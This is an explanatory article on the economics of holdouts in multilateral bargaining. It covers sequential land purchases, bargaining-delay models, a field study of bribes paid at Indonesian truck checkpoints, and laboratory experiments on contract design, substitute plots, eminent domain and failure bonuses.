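When Ann meets the third owner, she already has the other two plots, and one more signature will give her a project worth 100. What she paid for those plots no longer matters, so she and the third owner split the 100 equally. When she meets the second owner, she knows she will have to pay the third owner 50, so only 50 is left to share and the second owner gets 25. She and the first owner split the remaining 25, leaving each with 12.5.

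All three plots are equally necessary, but the last owner gets four times as much as the first. Ann's share halves with each additional owner. With ten owners, she would keep only 0.1 out of the 100. Even with three, she would not start if she first had to spend 15 on plans, although the project would be worth 85 more than it cost.

### When owners can choose their place

Now suppose Ann can visit the owners in any order and return to anyone who refuses. If the first owner turns down 12.5 and the other two then sign, he will be last and get 50. Ann can't pay him enough to give up that chance, because she expects to pay the other two 75, which leaves only 25 for him. Even an owner who thinks he is equally likely to sign first, second or last expects 29 on average, so he will refuse 25 unless he would lose a lot by waiting.

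If every owner reasons this way, nobody signs. But an owner who is sure the others will never sign gains nothing by waiting, and would accept a small payment. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) shows how these two incentives can balance, so that owners sign, but slowly.

In their model, a "principal", such as a developer or a lobbyist, needs the support of q out of n "agents". In each round, she meets one of the agents who have not yet signed, chosen at random. She makes the offer with probability φ, and otherwise the agent does. If they agree, the payment takes place at once. The project goes ahead when q agents have signed.

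Suppose a company needs land from three of five owners to build a railway station. The station is worth 100 to the company and 10 to each owner, whether or not he sells. The discount factor is 0.95, and the owners make every offer. The third owner to sign can demand the entire 100. The company foresees this, so it pays the first two owners nothing.

An owner who meets the company early can sign for nothing, which brings the station and his 10 closer, or he can hold out for a chance at the 100. If the others were signing promptly, he would hold out. In equilibrium, owners sign so rarely that the long wait makes the two choices equally good. When k owners have not yet signed and more than one signature is missing, the chance that a meeting leads to a deal is

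((1 − δ)/δ) × (10/100) × k.

The chance of a deal in any given round is 2.6% for the first deal and 2.1% for the second. On average, the first deal takes 38 rounds, the second about 48, and the third only one. The second takes longer than the first because four owners remain instead of five, so each has a better chance of being the last to sign.

If the station were worth 200 to the company, the first two deals would take twice as long, because the last owner to sign would get more while an owner who signed early would still get only his 10. Each owner's average payoff would fall from 2.7 to 1.6, because the owners would lose more from the extra delay than they would gain from the station's higher value.

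Iaryczower and Oliveros prove that when the project is valuable enough, any delay comes in the early deals. The principal can pay early agents only out of what she expects to keep after later deals, so if a later deal will leave her with nothing, she has nothing to offer the agents before it. For less valuable projects, delay can come at other stages.

### Why owners can gain by giving up power

The owners in this example would do much better if the company made some of the offers. The table shows the results of Iaryczower and Oliveros's equations for the station worth 100.

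| Offers made by the company | Average rounds to finish | Each owner expects | Company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 8% | 3 | 25.1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 12.1 | 68.2 |
| All | 3 | 8.1 | 88.0 |

If the company sometimes makes the final offer, it expects to keep part of the 100 and can use that money to pay the first two owners, who then sign at once. In this example, the owners do best when the company makes just enough offers to prevent delay. But even if the company made every offer, the owners would be better off than if they made every offer themselves.

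Larger groups have to give up more. Suppose the discount factor is the same, but a project needs the consent of 26 of 51 agents and is worth 300 to the principal and 30 to each agent. Even if the principal makes a fifth of the offers, roughly the first half of the deals still involve delay.

The delay in the station example disappears if the parties lose almost nothing by waiting and the company makes even a small share of the offers. The company can then wait for its turn to make an offer, while any owner who holds out risks losing his place to another. The theory therefore applies best when a round of talks takes a noticeable amount of time and the owners make nearly all the demands.

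Delay can also turn into complete failure. When a company takes over a firm, only the shareholders who keep their shares benefit from the firm's later success, so the prospect of finishing sooner gives none of them a reason to sell cheaply. Iaryczower and Oliveros find that if the shareholders have enough bargaining power, the talks never begin, even when the takeover would be worthwhile.

### When everyone must agree

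A project that needs every owner's signature gives each owner a veto. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) studied such a case, in which one player bargains with each of the others in turn and pays in cash. If the players are patient enough, delays can be long and grow quickly with the number of players. A large group may never agree.

Cai's game has equilibria with delay, but it also has equilibria without it. Iaryczower and Oliveros explain that the delay in his model depends on offers that treat the players differently according to their place in a fixed order. In their model, the agents are interchangeable and delay can be the only outcome. Patience makes delay possible in Cai's model, but removes it in theirs if the principal makes some of the offers.

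When the main player bargains with the others one at a time, agreement can be delayed even if the order isn't fixed. In *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (2009), the main player can move back and forth between the others and play them off against each other, but some equilibria still involve delay. The longest possible delay grows with the square of the number of players.

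The advice to give up power also fails when everyone must agree. If the company needed all five owners and made every offer, it could take the whole gain, including what the station is worth to the owners, so they would do better to keep their power, despite the delay. When the company needs only three owners, one who doesn't sign may still enjoy the station for free, so the company has to leave some of the gain to those who do sign as well.

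### Bribes on the road to Medan

A truck driver who must pay bribes at a series of checkpoints is in much the same position as Ann. He has to pass every checkpoint to deliver his cargo, and he cannot recover what he has already paid. If officers bargain with him, those nearer his destination should get more.

Olken and Barron tested this in Indonesia in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009). Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors dressed as drivers' assistants rode on 304 truck trips between Aceh province and Medan, the capital of neighboring North Sumatra. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, more than the driver and his assistant earned.

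Drivers typically paid between $0.55 and $1.10 at a checkpoint, sometimes in cigarettes. In 87% of cases, the driver handed something over and the officer took it without discussion. But drivers paid about 17% more when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5% more for each additional officer, so the amounts seem to reflect bargaining power.

Some checkpoints may charge more for reasons unrelated to their place on the route. Olken and Barron could allow for this because they observed trips in both directions. A checkpoint near Medan comes late in the trip for a truck from Aceh and early for a truck going the other way. They compared payments at the same checkpoint in the same month and allowed for differences between trips.

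On the 637-kilometer route between Meulaboh and Medan, payments rose by 16% from the first checkpoint to the last. On the route between Banda Aceh and Medan, they fell by an estimated 16% or so, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from a 46% fall to a 30% rise. Olken and Barron suggest that officers on the Banda Aceh route could not tell whether a truck was going all the way, because the route passes through other cities. That route also had fewer checkpoints, an average of 11 per trip compared with 27 on the Meulaboh route.

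The Meulaboh result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is much smaller than in Ann's example. If each officer took half of the remaining gain, payments would double from one checkpoint to the next. A rise of 16% over the whole route implies that each officer took only about 0.5% of the remaining gain. With bargaining power that weak, the expected rise on the Banda Aceh route would be about 6%, too small for this study to detect.

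During the survey, the government withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, but none from North Sumatra, under a peace agreement that ended a thirty-year civil war. The number of checkpoints on the Meulaboh route fell from more than 40 to about 15. In response, officers in North Sumatra raised their average bribe by between 0.5% and 0.8% for each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints.

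In Olken and Barron's explanation, an officer who sets a high bribe makes some trips unprofitable but ignores the money that the other officers lose as a result. With fewer officers, each can charge more before too many trucks stop coming. Drivers reported about 90 checkpoints per trip before the withdrawal and 18 afterwards. On the smallest estimate of how much the average bribe rose in response, this 80% fall would have reduced total checkpoint payments by only 51%.

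The trucks came from firms willing to cooperate, so they may not represent all traffic. But drivers had little reason to overpay in front of the surveyors, because they received a fixed sum for expenses and kept whatever was left. Direct observation also avoided the exaggeration found in interviews after the trips, in which drivers reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw on similar trips.

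### Changing when the owners get paid

Ann might try to weaken the last owner by promising to pay everyone only when the project is complete. Each promise then reduces the gain left for later owners, since she must keep all her promises if the project goes ahead.

This reverses the order of the payments instead of making them equal. If the first owner raises his price by 1, Ann will pay the later owners less, so her own payoff falls by only 0.25 and she has little reason to resist. If each meeting leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the owners get 50, 25 and 12.5.

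| How Ann bargains | First owner | Second owner | Third owner | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, paying on signing | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| One at a time, paying on completion | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Separately but all at once, paying on completion | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| With all three as one group | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 |

Ann earns no more by paying on completion, but she avoids the risk of spending 37.5 on two plots and then failing to get the third. The owners now have a reason to sign early, but they must wait for their money and may never get it if the project fails.

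If Ann negotiates with all three owners separately but at the same time, each splits with her what is left after the other two payments, so each gets 25. Compared with negotiating in turn, the last owner loses 25, the first gains 12.5, and an owner who doesn't know his place beforehand loses about 4 on average. If the owners bargain as a group, Ann gets 50 and the group gets 50. The owners get less in total than they would separately, but Ann can then afford to start projects that she would otherwise have to abandon.

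Payment on completion does not always prevent delay. Iaryczower and Oliveros show that if the agents make all the offers and the project is valuable enough, the slow equilibrium can survive, though other equilibria also become possible. They point to Detroit's bankruptcy, in which the city settled with its creditors one by one. It reached deals with two banks in December 2013, its pension plans in May 2014 and two bond insurers that autumn, and left bankruptcy protection in December 2014. In such cases, the losses creditors accept take effect only when the whole restructuring is complete.

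Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, ran a laboratory game in which one buyer bargained with two sellers. Some buyers bargained with the sellers in turn and others with both at once. Some contracts took effect only if both sellers signed, while others were binding immediately.

Swope and colleagues found that in sequential talks, only the first seller ever had an advantage, and only when contracts were binding immediately. Most sellers also said they would rather go first. Theory instead predicts that the first seller earns more if contracts depend on both signatures, and the second earns more if they don't.

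This is a serious problem for the idea that the last owner always does best. But the first seller could hold out without any penalty for delay, and an experiment with only two sellers is a weak test of an effect that should grow with the number of parties. The results on delay fit the theory better. Sellers bargained more aggressively in sequential talks, and immediately binding contracts led to more delay and more failures.

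### Giving the buyer other choices

Ann can also design the project so that she doesn't need every plot. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which buyers needed two of three plots and had up to ten rounds to get them. Each round of delay cost everyone 10% of their earnings. All 64 groups succeeded, taking an average of 1.85 rounds.

Under this remedy, one owner sells nothing and the others may have to accept less. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, found that competition between sellers reduced both holding out and the buyer's total bill. Making delay more expensive also reduced holding out, but left both buyers and sellers with lower payoffs.

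Winn and McCarter's experiment suggests that people often blame owners for failures that buyers cause. In it, a buyer needed two plots and made an offer to each owner in every round. Each owner knew what his plot was worth to him, and only the buyer knew what the pair was worth to her. Contracts took effect only if both owners accepted, and delay reduced everyone's earnings.

A buyer might offer too little for both owners to accept because, like Ann when she sold her painting, she risks losing the deal to get a better price. Suppose the pair of plots is worth 210 to her, and each plot is equally likely to be worth anything from 50 to 100 to its owner. If she can make each owner only one offer, she maximizes her expected profit by offering (210 + 50)/3, or 86.7, for each plot. Both owners accept only 54% of the time, although the plots are always worth more to her than to them. Owners who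 refuse do so because the offer is less than their land is worth to them, not because they are holding out for more than that.

Winn and McCarter compared three versions of the game. In the second, the buyer could purchase a less valuable substitute plot. In the third, she could use eminent domain, a legal power to force a sale. The price then depended on how much each side spent on a contest that represented a court case.

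| Version | Possible gains lost | Profitable offers refused by owners |
|---|---|---|
| Two owners, no alternative | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| Less valuable substitute available | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| Forced sale possible | 18.6% | 4.3% |

In the version with no alternative, 60% of the buyers' final offers were too low to maximize their profit. Adding an alternative reduced that figure to 22%, cut delay by 36% and almost eliminated failures. The improvement came from the buyers as well as the owners, because the buyers had less reason to bargain hard for the original plots.

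Forced sales removed most holding out, but the participants wasted as much as they saved. They spent money trying to influence the price, and some owners had to sell land they valued more than the buyer did. Winn and McCarter give a real example from Modesto, California, where the city spent $180,000 on legal fees to obtain a strip of land for $120,000.

A buyer who needs several signatures can instead promise a small bonus, paid only if the project fails, to each owner who signs. Suppose each owner expects nobody else to sign. Under an ordinary contract that takes effect only with enough signatures, he gains nothing by signing, so everyone may refuse. With the bonus, he is better off signing. If enough owners sign, the project goes ahead and the buyer pays no bonus.

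Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post by one of the researchers, reports an experiment on such bonuses. A sale required several owners to accept an offer, but an owner who refused could earn more if enough of the others accepted. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed. Owners who sign give up the chance to profit from other people's signatures, but unlike Ann's first owner, they get something if the project fails.
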